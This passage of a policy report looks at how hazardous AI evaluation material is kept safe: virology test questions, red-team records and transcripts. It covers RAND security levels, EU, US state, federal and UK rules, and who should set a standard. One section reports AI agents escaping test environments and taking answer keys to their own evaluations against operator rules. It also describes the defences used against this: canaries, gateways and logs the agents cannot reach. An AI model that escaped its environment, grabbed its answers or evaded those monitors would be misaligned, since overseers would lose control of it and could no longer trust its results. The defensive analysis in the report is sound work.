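The levels are useful because they replace vague promises of security with specific claims that an outside tester can challenge, such as "we can probably stop a criminal group or a dishonest employee." RAND stresses that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The roughly 30 experts it interviewed broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would significantly hinder the strongest ones.

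In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable. In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out the first revision of a standard for reaching it, aimed at AI data centres. The standard may eventually protect the computers on which a frontier model is tested, but it offers little to a university department that holds a file of test questions.

Weights are also much larger than tests. RAND relies partly on frontier models taking up terabytes, which makes them hard to steal from a system that limits how much data can leave. If 200 virology questions and their answers take up 300 kilobytes, a one-terabyte model is more than three million times larger. With a limit that made the model take a year to steal, the whole test could be stolen in about ten seconds. RAND recognised this problem with a model's architecture, which is small enough to leave "in the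 mind of an engineer", and left architecture out of its study.

A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), is a better guide because it covers information that spreads much as test questions do. It adapts the levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, which a thief might learn from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND notes that a developer can keep weights in one place, but that know-how spreads through code, documents, messages and people's memories.

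The new study's main defence is compartmentalisation, which limits where the complete information exists and who can see each part. For example, a test's 200 questions could be divided among four reviewers, so that one stolen account exposes 50. The study introduces formal classification, compartments and insider controls at the third of its five levels. That seems about right for hazardous virology answers, because the people most likely to leak them already have permission to read them, and RAND's SL2 for weights doesn't try to stop insiders.

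Both RAND frameworks let the organisation decide what deserves protection, so two evaluators could put the same file at different levels and both follow the method correctly.

### Two hundred virology questions

Suppose a virologist in the Netherlands and another in Canada write 200 questions with answers, without American funding. A British government institute runs the questions through a US developer's API to test whether the developer's new model could help someone make a dangerous virus.

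| Holder | Rules it must follow | Rules it could choose or agree to follow |
|---|---|---|
| The two universities | National law, including copyright and perhaps export controls | ISO/IEC 27001, TLP labels, an access committee |
| The British institute | British government rules on marking and storage, and its agreement with the authors | TLP labels, a disclosure clock, rotation |
| The US developer | Its agreement with the institute | SOC 2, RAND's levels, ISO/IEC 27001 |

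Almost none of the regimes in the table bind the virologists while they are writing the questions. Neither virologist is working for the US government, so the questions are not CUI and the government can't classify them. The questions aren't Restricted Data because they have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. If the Dutch virologist emails a draft marked TLP:RED, her Canadian colleague should keep it to himself, but only courtesy or a separate agreement obliges him to.

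Export control is the most likely exception. In 2012 the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent a journal his paper on how bird flu could spread between mammals. The 200 questions might also count as controlled technology, though export rules generally exempt basic research and public information. The virologists should ask their governments before exchanging the most hazardous drafts. If the questions were controlled, the Dutch virologist would need a licence to send the file to Canada, but the licence might not require anyone to rotate the questions or keep access logs.

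The British institute marks its London copy of the questions under its own government's rules and gives six staff members access. The copies at the two universities may have no official protection, and a thief would choose the least protected copy. To prevent this, the institute could, as a condition of its help, require the authors to store their copies equally securely, for example on a server it provides.

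The questions then go to the developer's API. The developer may have promised SL3 security for its weights, but that promise doesn't cover the log that receives the 200 questions. Its SOC 2 report may cover the log, if management included it. The contract is the institute's main protection, and the authors aren't parties to it unless the institute names them. Copyright gives the authors some rights in all four countries, but it protects their wording, not the knowledge. Somebody could paraphrase a question and its answer on a forum without copying a sentence.

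Suppose the model answers nine questions well enough to be dangerous. No regime in the table obliges the institute to report those answers to the developer, though its contract probably does. A 90-day deadline would be reasonable for fixing the model's safeguards. But the people who wrote the questions may not know that transcripts of the nine answers exist. The agreement should say who owns the transcripts, who may read them and who has to be told about a leak.

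If a US agency had hired the two virologists to write the test, it might have been able to mark the questions as CUI, provided they fitted a category in the registry. The contract could then have required both universities to follow SP 800-171. If the agency had classified the finished test, the virologists might not have been allowed to read their own work, since foreign citizens can't normally get a US clearance. Their governments would have had to arrange access for them.

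If the institute later gave the test to CAISI, the US copy might become CUI too, while the other copies stayed under their existing rules. AI laws may add duties for the developer or the institute, but no general regime covers all 200 questions the whole way from the authors' computers to the developer's log. At present only a chain of contracts can do that, and it has a gap wherever a holder forgets to pass on the terms.

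### What strict rules cost

Classifying every hazardous test would bring clear rules, trained staff and serious penalties, but it would also shrink the group of people able to write and check the tests. Suppose 30 virologists in the world know enough about one family of viruses to review a test's 200 questions, and six of them are citizens of the country that classifies it. If half of those six are willing to go through months of vetting, three reviewers are left. Checking every question twice independently, at 15 minutes per check, would take 100 hours. Each of the three would have to work about 33 hours, compared with a little over three hours each if all 30 could take part.

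The loss would be greater if the best reviewers were among the 24 foreigners. AI evaluation is an international field, and many small evaluators would have to exclude some of their staff or stop doing the work. NIH's ban excludes institutions in the listed countries in this way, regardless of the individual scientist's qualities.

Experts on model security have the same worry about strict measures. In RAND's interviews, the most controversial SL4 and SL5 measures were those that would harm productivity, collaboration and working culture. Some experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting know-how from the strongest states could require isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Few university virologists would accept those conditions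 to write questions occasionally.

Results would also be harder to check. A government could announce that a model had passed a classified virology test, and outsiders could not find out whether the test had 200 good questions or 20 poor ones. Faults like those in SWE-bench Verified might go unnoticed for years. A government that wanted to favour a domestic developer could also hide a bad result.

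The best reply to these objections is to set different obligations for different material. Suppose reviewers grade the 200 virology questions and find that 150 contain only what a student could learn from laboratory manuals, 40 contain specialised knowledge that could do some harm, and 10 would be dangerous to publish. The first group needs a short access list, file fingerprints and rotation. The second could go through an access committee that admits vetted reviewers from any country. Only the third would need clearances, compartments and an isolated room.

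Foreign reviewers could then check up to 190 of the 200 answers. The institute could publish a separate score for each group, with a statement from the cleared reviewers on how many of the 10 hazardous answers they disputed. The score for those 10 would be much less precise. If a model got half the answers in each group right, the 95% margin of error would be about 31 percentage points either way for the 10 and about seven for the other 190. The smaller group's score could show that a model knew something dangerous, but readers couldn't reliably use it to rank two models.

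Tiering works poorly when individually harmless items are hazardous in combination. Each of the 40 questions in the middle group might be acceptable alone, but all 40 together might show which steps of a procedure experts considered hardest. US classification rules let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something the individual items do not. A custodian should likewise grade the whole set as well as each question, and an access committee should track how many questions each applicant has already received.

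Grades also tend to rise, because a reviewer who is too strict rarely gets blamed for a leak. In the review of biology papers that Diggans described, the most cautious reviewers usually prevailed. Requiring a written reason and a review date for every strict grade would help. On that date, the custodian would have to show that the question was still hazardous or move it down a tier. The 10 dangerous questions might stay in the top tier for decades, but a question that had since appeared in a textbook could go to the reviewers whom the stricter grade had shut out.

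## What AI laws and official guidance require

Those who hold AI tests mostly choose their own security measures or accept them in a contract. Several recent laws also affect this material, mainly by binding developers, which must describe how they manage risk, and public authorities, which must protect what developers send them. Outside evaluators often hold the most sensitive questions, but they have few direct duties, and those depend on whom they work for.

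### The EU's confidentiality rule

Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act comes close to a custody rule. It requires the European Commission, national authorities and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application" of the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. Its aims include protecting trade secrets, public and national security, and the effectiveness of inspections and audits.

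Authorities must also request only the data they strictly need, protect it with adequate and effective cybersecurity measures, and delete it when they no longer need it. These duties cover most stages of handling a test file, but each authority decides, at least at first, what is adequate. One might log everyone who opens the file and keep the answers in a separate encrypted store, while another might think a password is enough.

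Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask the developer for source code and for access through an API or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An expert appointed by the Commission is clearly involved in applying the Act. The consortium adding SecureBio's virology questions to the Commission's assessment framework probably is too. If a developer gave either of them its red-team records, Article 78 would cover their copies.

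It is less clear whether the article covers an evaluator hired by a developer. Developers of the most capable models have to test them to comply with the Act, so their evaluators are arguably helping to apply it. A narrower reading would limit the article to people who work for the authorities. Even on the broad reading, the duty covers only information that someone obtains in the course of that work. A virologist who writes 100 questions herself hasn't obtained them from anyone. If she sends them to the Commission, it has to protect its copy, but the article doesn't cover hers.

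The Act also requires developers of these models to secure the model and its physical infrastructure. A file of evaluation questions is neither, although an intruder who can reach it may also be able to reach the model.

### The EU's Code of Practice

Developers can show that they meet their duties by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Charnock and colleagues quote an appendix under which signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The Code does not define how much access is sufficient for these evaluations, and the three access levels, AL1 to AL3, were partly a response to this.

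The omission affects how evaluators store sensitive material as well as the quality of their tests. An evaluator with AL3 access may hold the developer's red-team records and needs much stronger security than one with AL1 access, so it can't plan its storage until it knows which level of access it will get.

Signatories to the Code set their own security goal for their models, which must name the kinds of attackers their safeguards should stop, including insiders. Each developer therefore decides how strong its protection should be, within limits the Commission can question.

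Signatories to the Code also agree not to train on the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' tests of a released model without the evaluators' express permission. OpenAI made a similar promise for FrontierMath, but only verbally. The Code's commitment covers only training, so an engineer could still read the questions.

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies mainly to large developers, defined as companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The governor signed the bill in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers.

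From January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased model weights, but it doesn't have to describe how the developer secures evaluation sets or red-team records.

A custody standard could still become part of the framework, because developers also have to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. If NIST or an industry body published rules for storing tests, the framework would be a natural place for a developer to adopt them, and an auditor would have a reason to ask a developer why it hadn't.

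**Promises become enforceable.** A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For example, if a developer writes that it will encrypt outside evaluators' questions and delete them within 30 days of the test, then leaves them in a shared folder for a year, the state's Attorney General could seek a penalty. A developer that had promised nothing about the questions could do the same without breaking this part of the law.

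The law may therefore give developers a reason to keep their promises vague. Its ban on materially false or misleading statements covers what developers say about their practices, but doesn't require them to say anything about tests. If a standard were published, customers and auditors could compare a developer's framework with it, and the developer would find it harder to justify leaving tests out.

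The annual audit also starts in 2028. The developer must give its auditor all the material reasonably necessary to check compliance, which could well include red-team records. The developer may impose "security protocols" on the auditor, such as limits on notes and copies, a duty of confidentiality, or a requirement to read documents on the developer's premises.

These protocols are optional for the developer, and the Act puts no security duty directly on the auditor. An auditor that took transcripts home on an unencrypted laptop might break its contract or another law, but wouldn't face a penalty under this one. The Act requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and an accountant would also have a professional duty of confidentiality. But Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because traditional auditors may lack AI safety expertise and safety researchers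 may lack formal audit experience. A research group taking on its first audit may also have to set up secure storage from scratch.

The protocols' permitted purposes are protecting the developer's secrets and cybersecurity, national security, and public safety. Hazardous virology questions fall under public safety, but a harmless held-out set from an outside evaluator fits these purposes less well, even though an auditor could spoil it by passing it to another developer. The evaluator has no say in the protocols unless its contract with the developer gives it one.

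A developer could also use strict protocols to make an audit difficult. For example, an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare 400 transcripts. The audit report offers some protection, because it has to describe the auditor's methods and the nature of the information reviewed. An auditor who saw only 20 of the 400 transcripts could say so in the report. The developer has to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

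Latham & Watkins suggests that developers adapt the rules they already have for red-team evaluations and outside access to model weights. That would save time, but rules for protecting a developer's own material may not suit material that belongs to someone else. For instance, they might let the whole internal safety team see an evaluator's questions when the evaluator wanted only two named people to see them.

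The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. If it releases a model in February 2028 and withdraws it in February 2031, it must keep the report until February 2036. Keeping the report this long helps anyone investigating a problem that is discovered late. But the report may describe weaknesses shared by newer models, so the developer would need to protect it for all eight years. An auditor can reduce the risk by describing a weakness in the report and putting the working attack in a separate file that is kept for less time.

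Large developers must also send Illinois regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General must let only staff with a specific need to know see these summaries, and must protect them from unauthorised access. This is the Act's clearest rule on safeguarding records, though it gives no technical details.

The state may also receive full audit reports and auditors' working papers. The Act exempts these from freedom-of-information requests, but that exemption doesn't require anyone to encrypt the files or record who reads them. Illinois could easily extend the need-to-know rule to everything it receives from auditors.

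Developers have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". The definition covers theft or alteration of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it.

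If a thief copied the imaginary pathogen test from a developer's server, the developer wouldn't have to report it to Illinois, because the theft alone doesn't fit any of these categories. If the thief instead took a working jailbreak and used it to get the model's help with a biological attack, the developer might have to report the resulting harm, but an earlier warning would have been far more useful. The university that wrote the test couldn't sue under the Act, because only the Attorney General can enforce it.

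Federal rules could eventually replace some of these duties. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document that requires outside audits and has reporting rules at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Purely voluntary guidance wouldn't qualify.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. According to Latham & Watkins, both require large developers to publish a risk framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but neither requires an audit.

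In Illinois, an outsider will have a legal right to see material every year. In the other two states, the developer can decide whether to use an evaluator and what to show it, as long as it describes its approach in the framework. That discretion may reduce the number of outsiders who hold copies of sensitive records, but it will also reduce the number who can check the developer's claims.

California also generally allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A developer that operates in all three states will probably design its procedures around the shorter deadline. If it included lost tests in those procedures, it could warn the tests' authors within three days, although these states don't require it to.

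Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, dealt with who may check AI models. SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies to certify them, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. A register would be a convenient place to add custody rules, because an auditor that repeatedly lost test material could be removed. Under the Illinois model, each developer would have to find out the auditor's record for itself.

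### A classified federal test

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, creates a voluntary programme for testing models' cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works. National security agencies develop a classified benchmark, and a model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

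Government custodians of this benchmark must follow the ordinary rules for classified information and can face prosecution for mishandling it. These rules do not protect a similar cyber test that a private evaluator writes for its own use.

The federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake, which is a serious weakness in a secret test. If a broken task kept a dangerous model just below the threshold, the government might not ask for early access to it.

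As a remedy, the federation suggests bringing in research centres that already do secret work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They have secure buildings and suitable staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors them, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose standard they were checking. They could still find a task with no solution or a wrong answer, because that is a technical matter, and the extra copy would go to an organisation used to protecting secrets.

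The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The same idea would work for evaluators. If the security requirements were public, a small organisation would know what it had to do before an agency would lend it a sensitive test, and an arbitrary refusal would be easier to challenge.

Several AI companies also signed a White House accord in September 2026. It is voluntary, so it can't oblige a custodian to do anything.

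### Ten federal practices

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Several developers' models had escaped from test environments that summer. The practices use the term "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "AI". According to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order directs federal agencies to make this change. The center that led the work for NIST is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

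The guidance is about "SI control incidents", in which an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do and that breaks the operator's rules or controls. The National Law Review explains that an ordinary cyberattack targets a computer system, while in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem. An agent taking the answer key to its own evaluation against the operator's rules could be a control incident, but a person stealing the key is not. It also isn't a control incident if a criminal hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys, because the guidance treats the agent as having been instructed.

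According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should give agents only the information, systems and tools they need for the task, restrict network access to an approved list, and route it through a monitored gateway. A test custodian could apply this by keeping the answers, the scorer and the transcripts of earlier runs on a different machine from the agent.

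The agencies suggest placing canaries where an agent shouldn't be able to go. A custodian might put a fake answer file in a folder unrelated to the task and set an alarm to go off if anyone opens it. Unlike a canary string that later turns up in a model's training data, this kind of canary can reveal a problem while the test is still running. Its location has to stay secret, because an agent that knew about the trap could avoid it.

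After an incident, operators should preserve whatever they need to investigate it, including model weights, test environments, network logs and actions the system blocked. The logs should be time-stamped, hard to tamper with, inaccessible to agents, and detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did and its written reasoning. People should verify the key facts, and AI models from a different family than the one under investigation should cross-check them.

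This advice can conflict with a promise to destroy hazardous material quickly. Suppose a contract gives an evaluator 20 days to delete transcripts with dangerous biology answers, and on day 18 the model escapes from the test. The evaluator would have to break the contract to keep transcripts that could be evidence of the escape. The contract should allow the evaluator to keep the affected transcripts until the investigation ends, but let fewer people open them. The National Law Review advises organisations to reconcile these practices with their deletion schedules before an incident.

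Operators should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they weren't its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their security teams. They should also share lessons with others in the supply chain, including developers and evaluation providers, which would have helped Irregular's customers.

Sharing a transcript may, however, give an outsider a copy of the test. An evaluator can usually remove the questions and model answers and leave the commands, addresses and times, which a security team needs most. If the questions are important to the investigation, the evaluator could let the team read them under supervision.

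After meeting any legal reporting duties, operators should voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident. A model's failed attempt to get outside its environment to find the answer key might count. These reports would help the agencies begin to estimate how often models try to get hold of their own tests, which nobody knows now. But the estimate would be too low if developers reported only the attempts that were likely to become public anyway.

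A National Law Review article predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. That is plausible, since courts and insurers often need an outside standard and official guidance is easy to cite, but one of the article's authors belongs to a NIST consortium task force. For now, it is not illegal for an operator to ignore the practices. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

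MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main publication on incident response, with related guidance on incidents that involve training and testing data. This may address the theft of test questions and answers more directly than existing guidance does. NIST also plans to examine how organisations should keep logs of AI systems, which could resolve the conflict between preserving evidence and deleting hazardous answers.

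### Uplift studies

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft on November 24, with comments open until February 22. An uplift study measures how much an AI model helps people with a task, often by comparing a group that uses the model with one that doesn't. If the task relates to biological weapons, the participants' work can be as hazardous as the model's answers.

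Suppose a study has 40 people each spend a day planning a laboratory procedure, half of them with a model's help. It produces 40 plans, 20 sets of conversations with the model, and expert graders' notes on what each plan got wrong. The notes may be the most dangerous of these records because they could help someone correct a failed plan. The participants also retain whatever they learned.

Custodians can use the consultation to ask NIST for specific advice on this material. They could ask who should grade each plan for hazard, whether researchers should keep the corrections apart from the plans, and when to destroy both. Even the final document would be guidance on best practice, so it would be binding only if a funder or a contract required it.

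### The United Kingdom

UK AISI tests models by agreement with developers and has no statutory power to demand a model or set security rules for private evaluators. But its staff and contractors may have a stronger duty to protect test material than many people working under the new AI laws.

The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for government staff and contractors to disclose certain information without authority, including some information on defence and intelligence, and information likely to lead to a crime if disclosed. They also commit a crime if they hold a document containing such information because of their work and fail to take reasonable care to prevent its disclosure. Contractors must obey official instructions to return or destroy the document.

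A transcript that showed how to make a public model carry out cyberattacks could fall under this law. A contractor who borrowed it from UK AISI and left it on a train might have committed an offence, even if nobody used the attack. Grammar questions wouldn't qualify, and some virology questions would be hard to classify without knowing how much they would help a criminal.

This duty applies only to work for the government. A London university that wrote the same material for its own research, or a developer that kept its own red-team records, would have only its ordinary legal duties. The law leaves "reasonable care" to be judged case by case, so a small contractor would want UK AISI to specify in writing how to encrypt the material, who may read it and when to delete it.

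| Text | Who is bound | Material covered | Who sets the measures | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Authorities and others who help apply the Act | Information they obtain in that work | Each authority decides what is "adequate and effective" | EU and national law |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign | Their models, and evaluators' inputs and outputs in tests of released models | The developer, through its own security goal | The Commission, when it checks compliance with the Act |
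| Illinois SB 315: frameworks | Large developers | Unreleased weights, plus anything else the developer promises to protect | The developer | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315: audits | Auditors, if the developer imposes protocols | Material the auditor sees | The developer | The contract |
| Illinois SB 315: state records | The emergency agency and Attorney General | Reports on risks from internal use | The agency and Attorney General | No specific penalty |
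| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Frontier developers | Risk frameworks and incident reports | The developer, in its framework | Up to $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Risk frameworks and incident reports | The developer, in its framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies; developers take part voluntarily | Classified cyber tests | The NSA director sets the test standard; classification rules govern storage | Penalties for mishandling secrets |
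| Ten federal practices | Nobody | Agents' access, canaries, logs and incident reports | The operator, with advice from the agencies | None |
| NIST's draft on uplift | Nobody | Uplift studies | NIST proposes, after public comment | None |
| UK Official Secrets Act | Government staff and contractors | Documents they could not lawfully disclose | The government, through its instructions, and the courts, which judge reasonable care | Criminal prosecution |

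## Who should set the standard

Most AI laws and guidance leave the security measures to whoever holds the material, so three holders of the same test may follow three different sets of rules. A common standard could come from developers' contracts, bodies set up by evaluators or AI companies, formal standards organisations, national governments, the EU or an international network. Several bodies could also share the work, because grading the material, writing the controls, checking compliance, granting access and investigating losses require different skills and powers.

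None of the main proposals is about exactly this question. Hurel and colleagues come closest, but their proposal covers outsiders' access to models. The others cover who should write tests, how to make tests reliable or who should oversee auditors. Applying these proposals to the custody of tests is an inference, and the people who wrote them might disagree.

### Seven criteria

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues ask in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* whether a government institute, a contractor, a grant-funded third party or an AI company should write a given test. Their memo mentions nine criteria but lists eight, four about the risk and four about the method. They use the criteria first to identify who could write the test, and then to choose the most suitable candidate. Most of these criteria have counterparts for choosing who should set a standard.

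| Criterion | Question for a standard-setter | Nearest criterion in the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the hazard | Can it tell a dangerous answer from a textbook one? | Skills related to the risk and the method |
| Freedom from conflicts of interest | Would it gain from weak rules, or from rules its rivals can't meet? | Incentives to prevent the risk |
| Power to enforce | Can it make a careless custodian stop? | None |
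| Ability to handle secrets | Can it safely read the items it makes rules about? | Sensitivity of the information and security clearances |
| Speed of revision | Can it change a rule within weeks of an incident? | Urgency |
| Recognition across borders | Will a custodian in another country accept its rules? | None |
| Cost to small evaluators | Can a team of five afford to comply? | Cost of developing the test |

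The memo's other two criteria are the level of access to the model and how easily a government could verify that a test works. Access matters little here, since nobody needs a model's weights to write rules for storing evaluation sets and red-team records. Verification matters more, because a standard is useful only if somebody can check whether custodians follow it.

The two missing criteria, enforcement and recognition across borders, deserve more weight for a standard than for a test. Several organisations can write competing virology tests, and Thurnherr and colleagues want a market in which they do, but a custodian can't follow two contradictory rules for the same file.

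### Developers by contract

A developer can change its contracts in days, and Anthropic wrote new practices for evaluators soon after it discovered its models' break-ins. A developer also knows where its own model is weak, and it can enforce its terms by cutting off an evaluator's access. President Trump favours leaving developers largely to themselves. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that he praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

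The White House accord, which several companies signed, asks developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who may do this work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both meet the commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai's company sells such assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but her point also applies to the custody of evaluation material. Developers asked only to protect an evaluator's questions might encrypt them and limit access to named readers, or might simply keep them in a shared folder.

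Whoever defines what counts as sensitive can also discourage people from reporting problems. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but a developer that loses an evaluator's test shouldn't be the only judge of what its staff may say about the loss.

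Separate contracts also take more time to negotiate. If eight evaluators each work with five developers, and every developer has its own security terms, there are 40 sets of terms to negotiate. A small evaluator that spends 30 hours on each of its five sets would spend 150 hours before testing anything, compared with 30 hours for a single shared standard.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 40 experts contributed, proposes regular outside audits of leading AI companies. They note that evaluators now work under individually negotiated contracts with strict confidentiality, and that the public sometimes doesn't learn an evaluator's name. They recommend standard terms, partly so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Developers would promise not to view, keep or train on test inputs and outputs without the auditor's consent.

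This answers most of the objections well. A contract is still the quickest way to make a standard binding, but the developer shouldn't write the standard alone.

### Evaluators and industry bodies

Evaluators handle tests every day and know which leaks would ruin a test. Their organization, the AI Evaluator Forum, promotes AEF-1, the standard SecureBio follows. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, names five conditions for credible work inside a developer. Evaluators should be independent, represent a range of expertise, be open about their methods and findings, have protection from retaliation, and get the same access as highly privileged employees. The letter would limit the scope of confidentiality agreements and let developers redact findings only temporarily, for reasons such as security or privacy.

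None of the five conditions covers how evaluators should store sensitive records or how developers should treat evaluators' tests. But the letter describes its list as incomplete, so a condition on custody would be a natural addition. The letter also calls for such conditions to become standard, codified and enforced.

The main weakness of letting an evaluators' body set the standard is a potential conflict of interest. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan noted that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, which can create such a conflict, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An evaluators' body also has a reason to write rules that its members already meet, and to resist requiring them to report lost evaluation sets or red-team records.

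The Frontier Model Forum has the opposite bias, because AI companies support it. Its *Third-Party Assessments for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) collects member firms' practices and presents outside assessments as something to use "where appropriate". A standard from the Forum alone would probably protect developers' secrets better than evaluators' questions.

The RUSI taskforce proposes a "shared governance framework", in which both groups would write the rules with policymakers. Participants would first agree on common terms and access levels, then on shared practices for granting, securing, monitoring and revoking access. They would also report what goes wrong so that they could revise the rules. Hurel and colleagues suggest using existing meeting places, including both forums and their own taskforce.

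The opposing interests of developers and evaluators could make such a standard fairer. A developer would object to loose rules for red-team records, and an evaluator would object if the developer could read its questions freely. But neither group represents the public, and the two might easily agree to keep embarrassing losses quiet. The taskforce says only that organisers "should consider" including regulators. For a custody standard, regulators should be included from the beginning, along with universities and hosting platforms, which hold many of the copies.

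Shared governance also has no way to punish anyone who ignores it, which makes it a poor way to enforce controls, even though it is a good way to write them.

### Formal standards organisations

Formal standards are easier to use across borders. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three schemes that the British Standards Institution announced in October 2026. One assesses how a company manages the risks of an AI product, using an international standard and a framework from NIST. A customer in Japan could understand the resulting certificate without studying British rules, and a custodian's certificate could work the same way.

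Standards bodies have also begun to cover this kind of material. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, the European body ETSI wants AI platforms to protect datasets while storing, sending and processing them, and to keep AI-related logs securely. Those requirements suit a held-out set and its transcripts when both are on such a platform, but they don't cover draft questions on a virologist's laptop.

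The main doubt is whether formal standards can keep up with AI. Brundage and colleagues warn that traditional standards change over years, while AI capabilities change within months. General standards may also be too vague. NIST is preparing a first draft of an international standard on AI testing, but expects it to be a high-level framework that doesn't prescribe particular methods. NIST doesn't plan to maintain the draft, and will have no more influence over the final text than a typical contributor. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI because such AI raises problems that narrower systems don't.

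These objections are weaker for custody than for testing methods. Testers may need a new way to get a model's best performance every few months, but custodians have used access lists, encryption and logs for decades. Brundage and colleagues recommend keeping the goals stable and letting the practices change, and the same split would work here. A formal standard could require every custodian to be able to name everyone who opened a hazardous file. A shorter document, revised several times a year, could specify which files count as hazardous and how to set up the logs.

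### National governments and their security agencies

Some material is so dangerous that only a government can safely decide how to handle it. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that government institutes should themselves write the test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because writing it may require classified information. They also cite a study by Stein and colleagues of nine auditing regimes, which found that public bodies or their appointees tend to be more involved where the risks are high and the information is sensitive. Both conditions apply to securing the most hazardous answers.

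The memo also warns against exaggerating the need for clearances. Much of the work on biological tests involves harmless skills, such as troubleshooting a laboratory method. For a study of how much a model helps people with unclassified information, the memo recommends paying several third parties to develop tests and possibly requiring developers to produce some too. By the same reasoning, a security agency should grade the few most dangerous items but does not need to control every biology question.

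A government can also make mistakes that nobody outside it can notice. The Federation of American Scientists raises this problem with the classified US cyber benchmark, where one official both sets and applies the standard. Its proposed remedy, using federally funded research centres, would resemble FedRAMP, the US programme in which outside assessors check cloud services before federal agencies approve them. The federation considers the extra time and money manageable.

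The same separation would suit custody. When an agency grades a test as highly hazardous, another body should also check whether the agency's staff store it properly.

Governments without security agencies can still influence the standard. In September 2026 California enacted its proposals for approved verification bodies and a register of evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the governor also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether to require evaluators inside the most advanced developers and whether to define what counts as an adequate audit. If the state does define this, it could require auditors to store safely whatever they take away.

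Such rules apply only within one country, however. Hurel and colleagues warn that evaluators working in several countries could face contradictory requirements. One government might order an evaluator to destroy a hazardous transcript after 30 days, while another orders it to keep the same file for a year as evidence.

### The proposed EU taskforce

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, November 2024) proposed a permanent EU taskforce of vetted independent researchers to write and update standards for testing general-purpose AI. At the time, the EU was the only jurisdiction that required developers to run such tests. The taskforce would belong to one of two bodies created by the AI Act.

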